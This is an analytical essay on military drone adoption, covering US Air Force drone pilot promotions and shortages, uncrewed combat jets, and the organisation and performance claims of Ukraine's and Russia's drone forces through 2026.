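Military Times (2013) reported that Air Force officials expected it could take two decades for drone pilots' promotion prospects to match those of other pilots. GAO's figures show that most of the gap in promotion from major to lieutenant colonel, the rank that usually commands a squadron, closed in 2013.

| Year | Drone pilots | Fighter pilots | Bomber pilots | Transport and tanker pilots |
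|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 50% | 82% | 67% | 77% |
| 2010 | 44% | 84% | 72% | 78% |
| 2012 | 56% | 85% | 92% | 79% |
| 2013 | 76% | 83% | 85% | 72% |
| 2015 | 76% | 85% | 78% | 67% |
| 2017 | 75% | 83% | 78% | 72% |

Officials blamed the earlier rates on the practice of sending weaker candidates to drones, and they credited the new career field with the improvement. The dates cast doubt on the second claim. An officer usually comes up for lieutenant colonel after about 15 years, so nobody promoted in 2013 could have started out in a field that was then three years old. A more likely cause is that experienced pilots of crewed aircraft had switched to drones permanently. They made up 40 percent of drone pilots by the end of 2013. The numbers are also small, since the 75 percent rate for 2017 was 15 officers out of 20.

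The gap also appeared in promotions to colonel. In 2016 the Air Force promoted one of five eligible drone pilots to that rank, compared with 32 of 51 fighter pilots. This is weak evidence, because fewer than ten drone pilots were eligible each year from 2013 to 2017, but drone pilots also had proportionally fewer of the headquarters jobs that the Air Force uses to prepare officers for senior command. In fiscal year 2018 it reserved 83 of these jobs for drone pilots and 330 for fighter pilots, equal to about 3 percent of the drone pilots and 8 percent of the fighter pilots it required.

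Drone pilots also had no equivalent of the 1926 law that reserved carrier commands for naval aviators. No chief of staff has come from the drone force, though David Goldfein, a fighter pilot who led the Air Force from 2016 to 2020, had also flown the Reaper. The first officers to start out in the career field created in 2010 will not be candidates for general until the 2030s, so it is too early to judge the field by its lack of generals or to treat the case as evidence for or against Rosen's theory.

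### Shortages, and the Army's enlisted operators

The Air Force could not find enough pilots for its remotely piloted aircraft. In August 2015 its Predator and Reaper units had 908 pilots for 1,168 funded posts, a gap of 22 percent. By September 2019 they had 1,320 pilots, but the number of posts had risen to 1,652 and the gap was still 20 percent. Some of the new posts came from a 2017 policy of letting units alternate between combat and training, because crews who flew missions every day had little time to train. Few cadets wanted the job, although most of the groups of crew members GAO interviewed liked being able to affect the fighting every day.

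Unlike the Air Force, the Army uses enlisted soldiers with no training on crewed aircraft to operate its Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator also made by General Atomics. From 2012 to 2015 the Army had more than enough drone operators but trained them badly. In fiscal year 2015, 61 of the 73 units with the smaller Shadow drone flew less than half of the Army's yearly minimum of 340 training hours. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) cites an Army review in which most pilots in certain units had not completed basic training tasks. Fox News reported that operators told the auditors they spent much of their time on mowing lawns, cleaning and guard duty.

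Army drones also had more accidents than the Army's other aircraft, and officials partly blamed poor training. This does not show that the work needs an officer. The operators had too few hours, which would have hurt officers as much as enlisted soldiers, and the worst figures come from the Shadow, not the Gray Eagle. The Gray Eagle also takes off and lands automatically, so its operators skip the stage at which Predator pilots had many of their accidents.

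The Air Force later let some enlisted people fly the Global Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance drone, but let only officers pilot the armed Reaper. That suggests it cared more about who fired the weapons than about who could handle the aircraft.

### Identity or demand

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, the political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald attribute America's mix of uncrewed weapons to beliefs and service identity. Each service has an idea of what its people are for and favours uncrewed weapons that do not threaten that idea. Wider beliefs matter too, such as the belief that technology is transforming war, or that the country should risk machines before it risks lives. Advocates turn these beliefs into programmes, often after a shock such as Vietnam or the attacks of September 2001.

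The Air Force insisted on a qualified pilot to fly these aircraft, then on an officer, and it settled on the term "remotely piloted aircraft", which keeps the pilot in the name. The beliefs of troops on the ground also mattered. Macdonald and Schneider (2018) described drones as an accepted tool of American military policy in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, but many of the troops they surveyed, who direct air strikes, preferred a crewed aircraft if their own side was under fire.

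A rival explanation is the kind of war the United States was fighting. The Predator and Reaper are easy to shoot down, so they are useful mainly against enemies with weak air defences. The Air Force bought few in the 1990s because few commanders were asking for them, and bought many more once troops in Iraq and Afghanistan asked for them. The aircraft did worse against enemies with missiles. In the spring of 2025, the Houthis in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in about six weeks.

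Demand explains the timing and the numbers better than identity does, but it cannot explain who operated the aircraft. The Army and the Air Force flew similar aircraft in the same wars, yet the Army used enlisted soldiers as operators, while the Air Force insisted on officers through years of shortages.

### Uncrewed jets for fighter pilots

The Air Force's next uncrewed aircraft, called collaborative combat aircraft, are jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters. The first versions are for air superiority, the fighter pilots' own mission of defeating enemy aircraft. General Atomics builds one type, the Vengeance, and Anduril, a newer defence company, builds the other, the Fury. Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, report a combat radius of 700 nautical miles and calculate a price below $30 million each, about a third of an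 F-35's.

Software flies these jets and carries out general instructions, which can come from a pilot in another cockpit, so nobody needs to steer them from a console as a Reaper pilot does. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). In June, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were still competing to supply the software.

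In 2026 the drone wingmen were with test crews and an Experimental Operations Unit, whose members worked on a Fury in July at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, a main base for Reaper crews. General Kenneth Wilsbach said before he became chief of staff that the jets would have their own squadrons. The part-time Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve might get some of them (Losey, 2025, *US Air Force drone wingmen to get own squadrons, chief nominee says*).

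The programme is moving fast. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for what it hoped would be more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and in September it set a goal of at least 500 by 2032. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Fury fired a missile at a simulated target in July, that the Vengeance did the same in November, and that both were due to join an exercise in December. Maintenance is further behind. Harper's *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (2026) quotes the general in charge of it as saying in October that her command was "just starting" on a plan.

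For fiscal year 2027 the Air Force asked Congress for about $1.4 billion to develop the aircraft, $996.5 million to buy them and $150 million for advance purchases. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages fighter programmes, said in June that the first production batch would have to wait until Congress approved the money.

Officials describe the uncrewed jets both as extra capacity and as a way to do what crewed fighters do now. Harper reports that the Air Force expects them to add to the fleet, while Stassis (2026), in *Vengeance and Fury*, writes that they should fly many of the missions that crewed fighters currently fly. The jets can do both while the fleet is growing. In 2025 the Air Force still planned to buy at least 185 of its next crewed fighter, the F-47, with the uncrewed jets as escorts. Escorting is a supporting role, as spotting for battleships was for early aircraft, and it suits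 the fighter community. But 500 uncrewed jets would cost about as much as 165 F-35s, and a smaller budget could force the Air Force to choose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

Remote crews may lose work to these jets before fighter pilots do. A Reaper needs a pilot and a sensor operator for every hour it flies, whereas the new jets fly themselves and a fighter pilot can direct them. If the Air Force buys them instead of new Reapers, the remote-pilot career field it created in 2010 could lose its main task.

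## Ukraine's drone units, 2022–2026

In Ukraine, soldiers and volunteers brought drones to the front themselves, whereas the US Air Force bought its drones through official programmes and trained crews to fly them. Since 2022, Ukraine's armed forces have been deciding where to put drones in their organisation.

According to *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Warsaw research centre OSW, Ukrainian crews had used drones since 2014 to watch the enemy and correct artillery fire, and by 2015 some were dropping explosives from them. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, infantrymen began to scout and drop home-made bombs with "wedding drones", the small quadcopters that photographers fly (Bondarenko, 2026, *У Сухопутних військах ЗСУ створили Дронові сили*). The state gave front-line crews too little money, so volunteer networks raised more from the public, and people assembled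 drones in home workshops. Crews quickly got drones that suited them, but the workshops had no common standard. In 2025 Ukraine's specialist drone units were still flying more than 250 models.

The characteristic weapon of this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot watches its video through goggles and steers it into the target. It works like the television-guided bombs that closed the Thanh Hoa bridge, but it costs a few hundred dollars and needs no aircraft to carry it.

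Several of the best units started very small. Robert Brovdi, a businessman with no military background, founded Madyar's Birds in the summer of 2022. According to *DRONE LINE*, a recruitment page of the Armed Forces of Ukraine, the K-2 regiment grew from a small reconnaissance group and the Rarog regiment from a single company.

### Drone companies inside the brigades, 2023

In January 2023 General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander-in-chief, approved the first drone strike companies (Lozovenko 2023, *Ukraine's Armed Forces form world's first drone strike companies*). They belonged to the Army of Drones, a government project to buy drones and train crews. Its leading figure was a civilian, digital minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who announced on 28 March that three companies were ready (Shumilin 2023, *Ukrainian army forms 3 new strike drone companies*). After a year the project had 11 companies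 and 10,000 trained operators (Ukrainian News Agency, *11 drone strike companies created in AFU within Army of Drones*). OSW counts more than 60 drone formations of all kinds from this period.

Ukraine absorbed drones by placing drone companies in existing brigades, whose commanders came from the older arms and used the drones to help infantry and artillery.

### Two foundings, a year apart

Sources often confuse the creation of a separate drone branch in 2024 with the merger of the best drone units under one commander in 2025.

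| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 February 2024 | President Volodymyr Zelensky orders the government to look into creating a separate branch |
| 11 June 2024 | The armed forces officially establish the Unmanned Systems Forces under Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi |
| 25 June 2024 | A presidential decree enacts the Security Council's decision to create the branch |
| 16 September 2024 | Zelensky signs the law that gives it the status of a separate branch |
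| 9 February 2025 | The defence minister announces the Drone Line |
| 3 June 2025 | Brovdi becomes commander of the branch |
| 11 or 20 June 2025 | The branch and the Drone Line units form one grouping |
| 6 October 2026 | The Land Forces present their own drone directorate |

The decree of February 2024, which many accounts treat as the founding of the Unmanned Systems Forces, only instructed the government to "explore the issues", according to the text quoted in Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Create Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024). The Security Council decided to create the forces in June, and Ukrinform's *Zelensky approves NSDC decision to create Unmanned Systems Forces* reports that the government then had a month to send proposals to parliament.

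Sources that date the branch to 2025 are probably confusing two events that fell on 11 June. The armed forces established the branch on that day in 2024, and Brovdi signed his first order on the same day in 2025. Ukraine now celebrates 11 June as the branch's annual day. Even ArmyInform (2026), the armed forces' own news agency, opened an anniversary article by dating the branch to June 2025, but later listed the 2024 decrees. It dates the grouping to 20 June, whereas Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* (2025) gives 11 June. The earlier date may mark the order to merge and the later one the merger's completion.

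At first the new branch had little to command. Stepanenko (2024), in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*, lists its duties as supplying drone units, training specialists, planning operations and working with manufacturers. Existing drone units stayed in their brigades. Sukharevskyi promised not to "take away and drag" them out, which he said would be destructive. (Russia, which later set up a similar branch, began by breaking up many of its informal teams.)

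### The Drone Line and Brovdi's grouping, 2025

In February 2025 the defence minister, Rustem Umerov, announced the Drone Line project on Facebook, calling it "the new standard of war" (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Ukraine's defence minister announces launch of revolutionary Drone Line project*). The government gave more people, equipment and money to five successful units: Madyar's Birds, K-2, Rarog, Achilles and the border guards' Phoenix. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Launches ‘Drone Line’ Doctrine to Strengthen Frontline Defense* reports an extra 4.6 billion hryvnias, roughly $110 million, for the project.

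The five units were to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep in which drones would find and attack anything that moved. Umerov also spoke of joining infantry and drones in "a single strike system", according to Long War Journal's *Ukraine bets on unmanned systems with expansion of best drone units* (2025), so the plan still included infantry. Recruiters looked for civilians, soldiers who wanted to transfer and men who had left their units without permission. This gave infantry commanders some reason to worry, because an infantryman who could become a drone pilot had good reason to ask for a transfer.

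In June 2025 Brovdi replaced Sukharevskyi, and 12 units, including the Drone Line, came together under his command. OSW dates the appointment to July and attributes it to a quarrel between Sukharevskyi and General Oleksandr Syrskyi, commander-in-chief since February 2024. In its account, Syrskyi had underestimated drones and blocked Sukharevskyi's plans, and he did not want to work with a popular young colonel, whereas Brovdi had no allies in the defence establishment and would depend on Syrskyi. This is one institute's reading, but the appointment was unusual whatever the reason, because Brovdi was a major who had been a civilian four years earlier and he now commanded a branch.

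The sequence fits Posen's theory better than Rosen's. Ukraine was in danger of losing the war, and the president and a civilian minister pushed for drone units while the most senior general hesitated. Mavericks supplied the expertise. Rosen would expect a new arm to take a generation to develop, but this one went from its first companies to a separate branch in about 18 months. Rosen's point about promotion still partly holds, because Brovdi commands only drone units, while officers from the older arms run the corps and the army as a whole.

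### A second drone force in the army, 2026

Brovdi's branch kept growing into 2026. By June two of its regiments, Rarog and Achilles, had become brigades, according to the President of Ukraine's *Unmanned Systems Forces Are a Fundamental Guarantor of Ukraine’s Security* (2026). In August RBC-Ukraine's *У складі ЗСУ з'явиться нова 446-та бригада безпілотних систем* (2026) listed two more drone brigades, the 445th and the 446th, and a naval drone battalion. The army was forming five mechanised brigades at the same time, so it was still creating units of the older kind.

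Mykhailo Drapatyi became Ukraine's commander-in-chief in July 2026. *Ukraine General Expert in Drones, Defense Tactics Gets Top Military Job* (Korshak, 2026) reports that he was popular with soldiers because he preferred drones and firepower. But he had few recruits to assign, and he chose to fill existing units before creating new ones. In a December interview published by the Ukrainian site Texty, the commander of the planned 446th Brigade said it would instead be a regiment, "Joker", which could grow into a brigade if it did well (*Чому в Силах безпілотних систем замість 446-ї бригади формують окремий полк «Джокер»*, 2026).

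The army had meanwhile built a drone force of its own. Bondarenko describes a standard pattern: a drone company in every battalion, a drone battalion in every brigade and a drone regiment in every corps, with more drone units in the artillery and reconnaissance. In October 2026 the Land Forces presented these units together as "Drone Forces" and introduced the directorate that recruits, trains and develops them. Its head, Colonel Andrii Ostapenko, said the name was an internal brand, not a new branch. Texty reported in *У Сухопутних військах створили Дронові сили* that he also denied competing with Brovdi's force.

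Ukraine has therefore added a new branch to its armed forces, the Unmanned Systems Forces, while the army's infantry and artillery have absorbed drones so thoroughly that every battalion should have its own drone company. The army's part is larger. Brovdi said in June 2026 that his branch accounted for every third drone and every third target hit, which leaves about two-thirds of both to the rest of the armed forces.

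The division of labour causes friction when a corps commander is responsible for a sector in which Brovdi's crews are also fighting. In December 2026 Drapatyi said he favoured a single commander for all forces in an area but would keep the present arrangement because the two sides had settled their misunderstandings. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026) reports that Drapatyi also announced a permanent headquarters to plan attacks far behind the front, replacing a temporary joint centre. The new headquarters would not change the branch's combat units, though he was considering more crews for long-range strikes.

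### How a strike becomes a point

Ukraine counts drone strikes in unusual detail because it allocates drones according to the count. Crews keep the video from their drones and record each attack in an electronic combat log, which Brovdi's branch introduced on 1 July 2025. Staff check the footage before confirming a hit in Delta, the armed forces' digital network for sharing maps and reports. In February 2026 Syrskyi said that every strike the branch claimed had to be verified (Litnarovych, 2026, *Ukraine’s Combat Drone Effectiveness Jumps From 4% to 33%*).

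Units earn points for confirmed hits and can exchange them for drones and other equipment in a government online shop. In the spring of 2025 a unit earned 40 points for destroying a tank and six for killing a soldier. Later that year the government doubled the reward for killing a soldier to twelve points. Euromaidan Press writes that Brovdi's units obtained many of their drones with these "e-bonuses".

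The scheme sends drones to crews who have shown that they can use them, and headquarters learns within days which models work. The government can also change which targets crews pursue by changing the rewards for hitting them, without issuing an order. But a crew that hits little because it covers a quiet sector, or because it mostly finds targets for the artillery, will fall behind in supplies unless someone corrects for it.

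### What the official figures measure

| Measure | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The branch's share of personnel | 2.2% | The branch, September 2025 |
| The same | 3% | ArmyInform, June 2026 |
| The branch's share of all confirmed targets | 21% in May 2025, 36% in July | The branch, September 2025 |
| The branch's share of effective fire damage | 33%, up from 4% in summer 2025 | Syrskyi, February 2026 |
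| All drones' share of firepower at the front | About 60%, with artillery at about 40% | Syrskyi, February 2026 |
| All drones' share of Russian casualties | 70–80% | Press estimate in OSW, 2025 |

In all the figures, a very small part of the armed forces scores about a third of the confirmed hits, but the starting points differ. Syrskyi's 4 percent for the summer of 2025 and the branch's 21 percent for May 2025 cannot describe the same thing. Syrskyi may have meant the Unmanned Systems Forces before the Drone Line units joined. If so, much of the rise came from moving successful units into the branch.

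The branch's report on Brovdi's first 100 days has a similar problem. It claims 76,859 targets destroyed or damaged, 805 percent more than in the previous 100 days, or about nine times as many. Over roughly the same months, the branch's share of all confirmed targets rose only 1.7 times. Both can be true only if the total for all Ukrainian forces grew about fivefold between the two periods. More likely, the earlier count covered fewer units or recorded targets less completely.

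Selection also complicates the comparison between 2 or 3 percent of the people and a third of the hits. The government chose the Drone Line units because they were already the best, and six of the branch's units ranked among the top 13 of about 500 in the country. Brovdi wants his branch to have 5 percent of all personnel and expects it then to score more than half of all confirmed hits. The next recruits will probably be less productive than the first, because they will not come from the five best units in Ukraine. The percentages are also shares of all personnel, including those in rear areas and headquarters, most of whom never fire at anything.

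For the year to June 2026 the branch claimed 1.65 million missions, about 350,000 targets and 100,082 Russian casualties, of whom 53,477 had died. In most wars the wounded outnumber the dead, often by about three to one. The branch claimed more dead than wounded, which could mean that drones kill men whom nobody can evacuate, or that crews return to kill the wounded. It could also mean that deaths are easier to see on camera than wounds, and that deaths earn more points.

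Zelensky's estimate that the branch caused nearly $40 billion of damage in a year is the least reliable figure. razomua.media's *Drones Instead of Artillery* (2026) notes that nobody has published the method behind it or checked it independently. The total probably values equipment at the price of new Western equivalents, so an old Soviet launcher would count as much as a modern one.

Three further biases apply to almost all these figures. First, crews gain equipment from confirmed hits, so they have a motive to report every doubtful one, and verification by their own side may not remove all of them. Second, drones film their own attacks and shells do not, so staff can credit a drone with a vehicle that a mine or shell had already stopped. Third, a hit may not destroy its target. OSW cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to do so, mainly because of jamming and added armour.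 Independent estimates also attribute most casualties to drones, so these biases do not make the broad picture wrong, but they do make small changes in the percentages nearly meaningless.

### What tanks and artillery lost

Drones forced both armies to pull tanks and guns several kilometres back from the front line, according to OSW. Euromaidan Press describes armoured assaults as nearly impossible by late 2025. Brovdi's branch alone claimed hits on 817 tanks in a year. By February 2026, Syrskyi put the kill zones at 15 to 20 kilometres deep. A tank needs most of an hour to cross that distance over broken ground, and enemy drones can see it the whole way.

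Tanks have therefore lost much of their main task, the massed breakthrough that armies had expected of them since the panzer divisions. In 2025 the Ukrainian army also converted tank brigades such as the 17th into heavy mechanised brigades, which kept the crews and tanks but combined them with more infantry. Drones had not changed any arm this much by 2024. The change still falls short of replacement, because the army did not disband its tank force or give its posts to drone pilots.

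Artillery is no longer the main cause of casualties, but it still provided about 40 percent of front-line firepower in early 2026. Drones gained ground partly because shells were scarce, and OSW explains that they often made up for the shortage. If Ukraine had received as many shells as it wanted, the split would probably be different. OSW also credits artillery and anti-tank missiles with a critical part in stopping Russian breakthroughs, particularly by hitting the supply lines behind them. Artillery can fire despite jamming or fog, and it can keep a road junction under fire all night.

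Drones have also made artillery more effective. Correcting artillery fire was one of their first tasks in Ukraine, as it was for aircraft over the land fronts of the First World War, and it remains a large part of their work. Nearly half of the 402,000 flights in Brovdi's first 100 days were strikes, and the rest were reconnaissance.

Other work took nothing from the older arms. The branch's long-range drones have hit refineries and factories up to 2,000 kilometres inside Russia, which few other Ukrainian weapons could reach. The branch also shot down about 7,600 of Russia's long-range attack drones in a year, many of them with small interceptor drones. That took some work off Ukraine's air defence crews, who were glad to save missiles for targets that cheap drones could not catch.

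### Infantry and ground robots

The infantry has the worst shortage of people. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line units often have 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they should have, and some only 30 percent. In some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, and analysts put the overall shortfall at 300,000.

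Drones now provide much of the defence that a full trench line once did. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen operators with enough drones can defend several kilometres of front that dozens of men used to hold. The infantry still occupy small, scattered positions, where they watch for Russians who get through, fight them at close range, and show by their presence that Ukraine controls the ground.

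Ground robots, which are remote-controlled tracked or wheeled vehicles, have taken over some of the most dangerous work around those positions. They bring up ammunition, lay mines and evacuate the wounded. In October 2026 the Land Forces said that aerial and ground drones carried out up to 90 percent of front-line logistics, 70 percent of reconnaissance and half of the evacuations of wounded men under fire. These figures come from an event to present the new Drone Forces, and Bondarenko does not say how the army counted them. They are roughly plausible, because a truck is an easy target anywhere in the kill zone.

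None of these jobs was the infantry's main task. Infantrymen who get their supplies by robot are still infantrymen, and the robot's crew often belongs to the same brigade. The officers at the October event also said that machines take over tasks but do not replace the soldier at the front.

### Do drones displace the older arms or depend on them?

Livingstone argues that Ukraine now uses drones, robots, sensors, minefields and drone-directed artillery to replace infantry "in many cases", rather than merely to supplement it. ArmyInform goes further, claiming that an independent drone branch can produce strategic effects against an equal enemy. OSW, by contrast, expects drone use to keep growing but considers drones a complement to conventional weapons that is unlikely ever to replace them completely. In early 2025, Syrskyi wrote in an account of a meeting about drones that "the front line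 is defined by infantry positions" (Odessa Journal, 2025).

These views differ mainly over why the trenches are empty. The main reason is that Ukraine could not find enough soldiers, and drones have let it survive the shortage. If drones had made infantrymen unnecessary, one would expect Ukraine to cut the posts and retrain the men, but it has done neither. The army has not lowered the authorised strength of the units that are at half strength, and in the summer of 2026 it was planning new mechanised brigades. In the terms used for the other cases, drones have substituted for missing infantry but have not replaced the infantry as a branch.

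This could change. After years of shortage, a government that has learned to hold a front with a dozen men per sector may decline to pay for more once the war ends. Ukraine's 2025 budget already set aside 775 billion hryvnias, about $18.5 billion, for domestically made drones, and the government later added another $5 billion.

Kuo's account of British armour is a warning for Ukraine, which is in a "wicked mismatch" of its own. So far Ukraine has avoided the worst British mistake by putting most of its drones in brigades that also have infantry and guns. But its front line is dangerously thin, and when fog or jamming grounds the drones, 12 men cannot stop an attack along 10 kilometres.

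Ukraine is a fairer test than Biddle's Gulf War of the claim that drones have revolutionised land war. Two large armies with cheap guided weapons, each learning from the other, have fought for years without a decisive result. The front has become wider and emptier, and attackers move in twos and threes. How soldiers live and die there has changed enormously, but the result looks more like the deadlock of 1915 than the German breakthrough of 1940. The remedies, such as dispersal, digging, armour and jamming, are also old.

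Conditions at the front also favour drones. It is more than 1,200 kilometres long and heavily mined and fortified, which slows attackers and splits them into the small groups that drones attack most effectively. Neither side can fly crewed aircraft freely over the other's lines. An army that could bomb drone crews and their workshops from the air might find the kill zone easier to cross, though nobody has tried this against an enemy with as many drones as Ukraine. American officers and politicians draw very different lessons from Ukraine, partly because they disagree about how unusual these conditions are.

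### Piloted drones and autonomous ones

Almost all of this force is piloted. A person normally flies an FPV drone until it hits or fails, and often a second person flies a reconnaissance drone to find the target. Long-range drones mostly follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates, as a satellite-guided bomb does, so they fly themselves but do not choose what to hit. No official source gives the number of drones that use artificial intelligence.

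Jamming is the main reason to make drones more autonomous. The radio link between pilot and drone is easy to disrupt, and OSW cites an estimate that jammers stopped up to 75 percent of the drones that both sides used in 2024. The link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and loses its line of sight to the pilot's antenna. Ukrainian engineers therefore built software that recognises the target in the camera's picture. The pilot picks a vehicle, and the drone follows it without the pilot's help for the last few hundred metres.

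Such a drone resembles a homing missile and does not count as an autonomous weapon, because a person has selected the target. OSW found in late 2025 that the software was not ready for large-scale use, because the cheap cameras sent poor pictures and the algorithm could not reliably steer for a tank's weak spots.

Russia found a simpler way around jamming, a drone that unrolls a thin fibre-optic cable behind it. The cable carries the picture and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine had tried such drones in 2023 and dropped them in favour of artificial intelligence. Russia introduced them in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped drive Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian units got their first ones that April. The cable adds weight and cost and leaves less room for explosives, but it kept a human pilot in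 control while artificial intelligence did not yet work well.

Ukraine has also begun testing drones that find and attack vehicles on their own, and swarms that coordinate without a person. In late 2025 an operator at a command post still decided whether to strike, but OSW thought it only a matter of time before Ukraine handed that decision to the machine. Ukraine has a strong incentive to do so because pilots are scarce too. Brovdi's "Standard-10" sets a target of ten confirmed casualties a month for each strike crew, and the defence ministry's goal is 50,000 a month. At that rate Ukraine would need 5,000 strike crews if drones caused all the casualties, plus mechanics, drivers and reconnaissance pilots to support each crew.

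As of December 2026, the army still expected to meet its needs with people. Drapatyi said that adding strike drones every day would require additional crews, which the army would form.

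## Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, 2024–2026

Russia's drone crews started much as Ukraine's did, as informal teams in ordinary units, relying on volunteers for money, training and aircraft. Ukraine left most of its teams in their brigades and built a separate branch alongside them, while the Russian defence ministry first tried to take control of its teams.

### From informal teams to a declared branch

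The informal drone teams took men from the Russian infantry. On paper, many drone operators were still riflemen or snipers. Stepanenko cites Russian sources who described companies with 20 men for assaults and 70 who flew drones, ran communications or evacuated the wounded. In the late summer of 2024, commanders began to break up some teams and send their members forward. Two prominent operators, known as Ernest and Goodwin, died that September in an assault near Pokrovsk, where they had reportedly been sent as punishment for criticising their command. In December, Stepanenko warned that central control might slow Russian innovation, because independence had let the teams adapt quickly.

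Meanwhile the ministry was building a drone unit with central funding and unusual freedom. Andrei Belousov, a civilian who had led state drone projects before becoming defence minister in May 2024, founded the Rubikon centre on 2 August. Rubikon, part of the ministry's directorate for research and special projects, develops and tests drones, trains other units and sends its own detachments to the front.

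The separate branch took longer to create. In November 2024 a journalist asked President Vladimir Putin whether Russia should follow Ukraine's example, and he replied that the ministry was considering it. Belousov announced the plan on 16 December. According to Parfonov's *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization* (2026), the branch got a headquarters on 1 March 2025. On 12 November 2025 its deputy commander, Sergei Ishtuganov, told a Russian newspaper that it had regiments and battalions fighting "under a unified plan" (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces*, 2025).

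The founding date is less certain than that interview suggests. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* attributes the branch to an order Putin gave in autumn 2025, but The Insider noted that November that no such decree was public. The ministry declared the branch fully formed in December, yet in August 2026 Putin told the branch's new commander to finish forming it, according to Meduza's *Putin has reshuffled Russia's military command. Here's what you need to know* (2026).

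### Who commands the drone brigades

Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) lists the eight drone brigades that analysts had identified by November 2026 and the command each answered to. Most belong to a military district, a regional command that raises and trains troops, and fight with one of the groupings of forces that each cover part of the front.

| Brigade | Answers to | Fights with |
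|---|---|---|
| 26th | Airborne Forces | Dnipro grouping |
| 27th | Southern Military District | Southern grouping |
| 37th | Leningrad Military District | Northern grouping |
| 38th | Moscow Military District | Western grouping |
| 40th | Central Military District | Central grouping |
| 41st | Eastern Military District | Eastern grouping |
| 50th "Varyag" | Supreme commander's reserve | None listed |
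| Grom Kaskad | Supreme commander's reserve | None listed |

Putin is the supreme commander, so Moscow can send the last two anywhere. The Estonian service places Grom Kaskad in the Aerospace Forces, Russia's air force. The command of four more brigades was still unconfirmed.

Each of the five districts already had a drone regiment (listed in Defence24's *Russia bets on drone forces*). Illia Pavlenko, a former deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Russia planned to turn these five regiments into brigades during 2026 (Militarnyi, *Focus on Drones and Ground Forces*, 2026). Militarnyi confirms the conversion for two of them, the 37th and the 40th.

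Below the brigades, the older arms have their own drone units. The ministry is placing drone battalions in artillery, engineering, and nuclear, biological and chemical defence brigades. Army and corps headquarters have drone departments, and divisions, brigades and regiments have smaller drone staffs. In November 2026 Deputy Defence Minister Viktor Goremykin said that every combined-arms formation now had drone units, as did the Airborne Forces and other services and branches (RIA Novosti, *Беспилотные подразделения создали во всех общевойсковых соединениях*, 2026).

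The other armed services also kept the drones that suited their work. In 2025 the Aerospace Forces formed five detachments at airfields to launch long-range Geran attack drones, and the navy has been forming regiments of uncrewed attack boats. Engineers operate many of the ground robots, which they use to lay and clear mines.

The new branch's headquarters has less power than its name suggests. It plans purchases and repairs and collects the units' requests, but the ministry directorate that owns Rubikon signs the contracts for most drones. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, in *Войска беспилотных систем возглавил генерал-полковник Денис Лямин* (2026), gives the new commander's title as chief of the branch's directorate and describes his work as equipping and training the drone units, which already operate within the regular groupings.

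Russia has added a branch that sets standards, trains crews and holds a small reserve, while the army, the air force and the navy have absorbed the drones themselves. In May 2026, Brovdi expected a new Russian grouping to take in most of the country's drone units (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia copies Ukraine's drone force model and boosts UAV numbers on front*). Six months later, six of the eight brigades still answered to districts or the Airborne Forces.

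In December 2025 Russian media named Yuri Vaganov, a businessman from the Moscow region, as head of the Unmanned Systems Forces. Pro-war bloggers attacked the idea, and it remains unclear whether he ever held the post. Putin appointed Colonel General Denis Lyamin in August 2026. Lyamin graduated from a tank school, led an army and then served as chief of staff of the Central grouping (Antonov and Trevelyan, 2026, *Putin names head of new Russian drone forces in military reshuffle*). He has more standing with other generals than Ukraine's Brovdi, a former businessman, but his appointment offers little encouragement to Russian drone pilots who hope to become generals.

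### How many people the branch has

Almost every public figure for the branch's size comes from Ukrainian officers.

| Date | People | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 87,000 | Pavlenko |
| Start of 2026 | 86,000 | Brovdi |
| 1 April 2026 | 101,000 (forecast) | Syrskyi |
| 1 May 2026 | 114,000 | Brovdi |
| End of 2026 | 165,000–168,000 (Russian target) | Foreign Policy Research Institute; Brovdi |
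| End of the expansion plan | About 210,000 (Russian target) | Russian planning documents |

Brovdi's estimates in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026) imply growth of 7,000 people a month, about the pace needed to meet the target for the end of 2026. Brovdi has a motive to stress Russian growth because he wants a larger branch, but the three officers' figures are consistent with one another.

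Lyamin probably does not command all 87,000 people. Pavlenko said Russia had seven drone regiments and 25 battalions. The staffing tables that Parfonov quotes allow 1,739 people for a district's regiment and 490 for an army's battalion, so at full strength these units would have about 24,400 people (7 × 1,739 + 25 × 490). Rubikon and a few other formations add several thousand more. Well over half of the 87,000 must therefore be in training, in support or in small drone units inside ordinary regiments. Some of the growth may also be relabelling, because the total rises when the ministry registers an existing crew, even though no more drones are flying.

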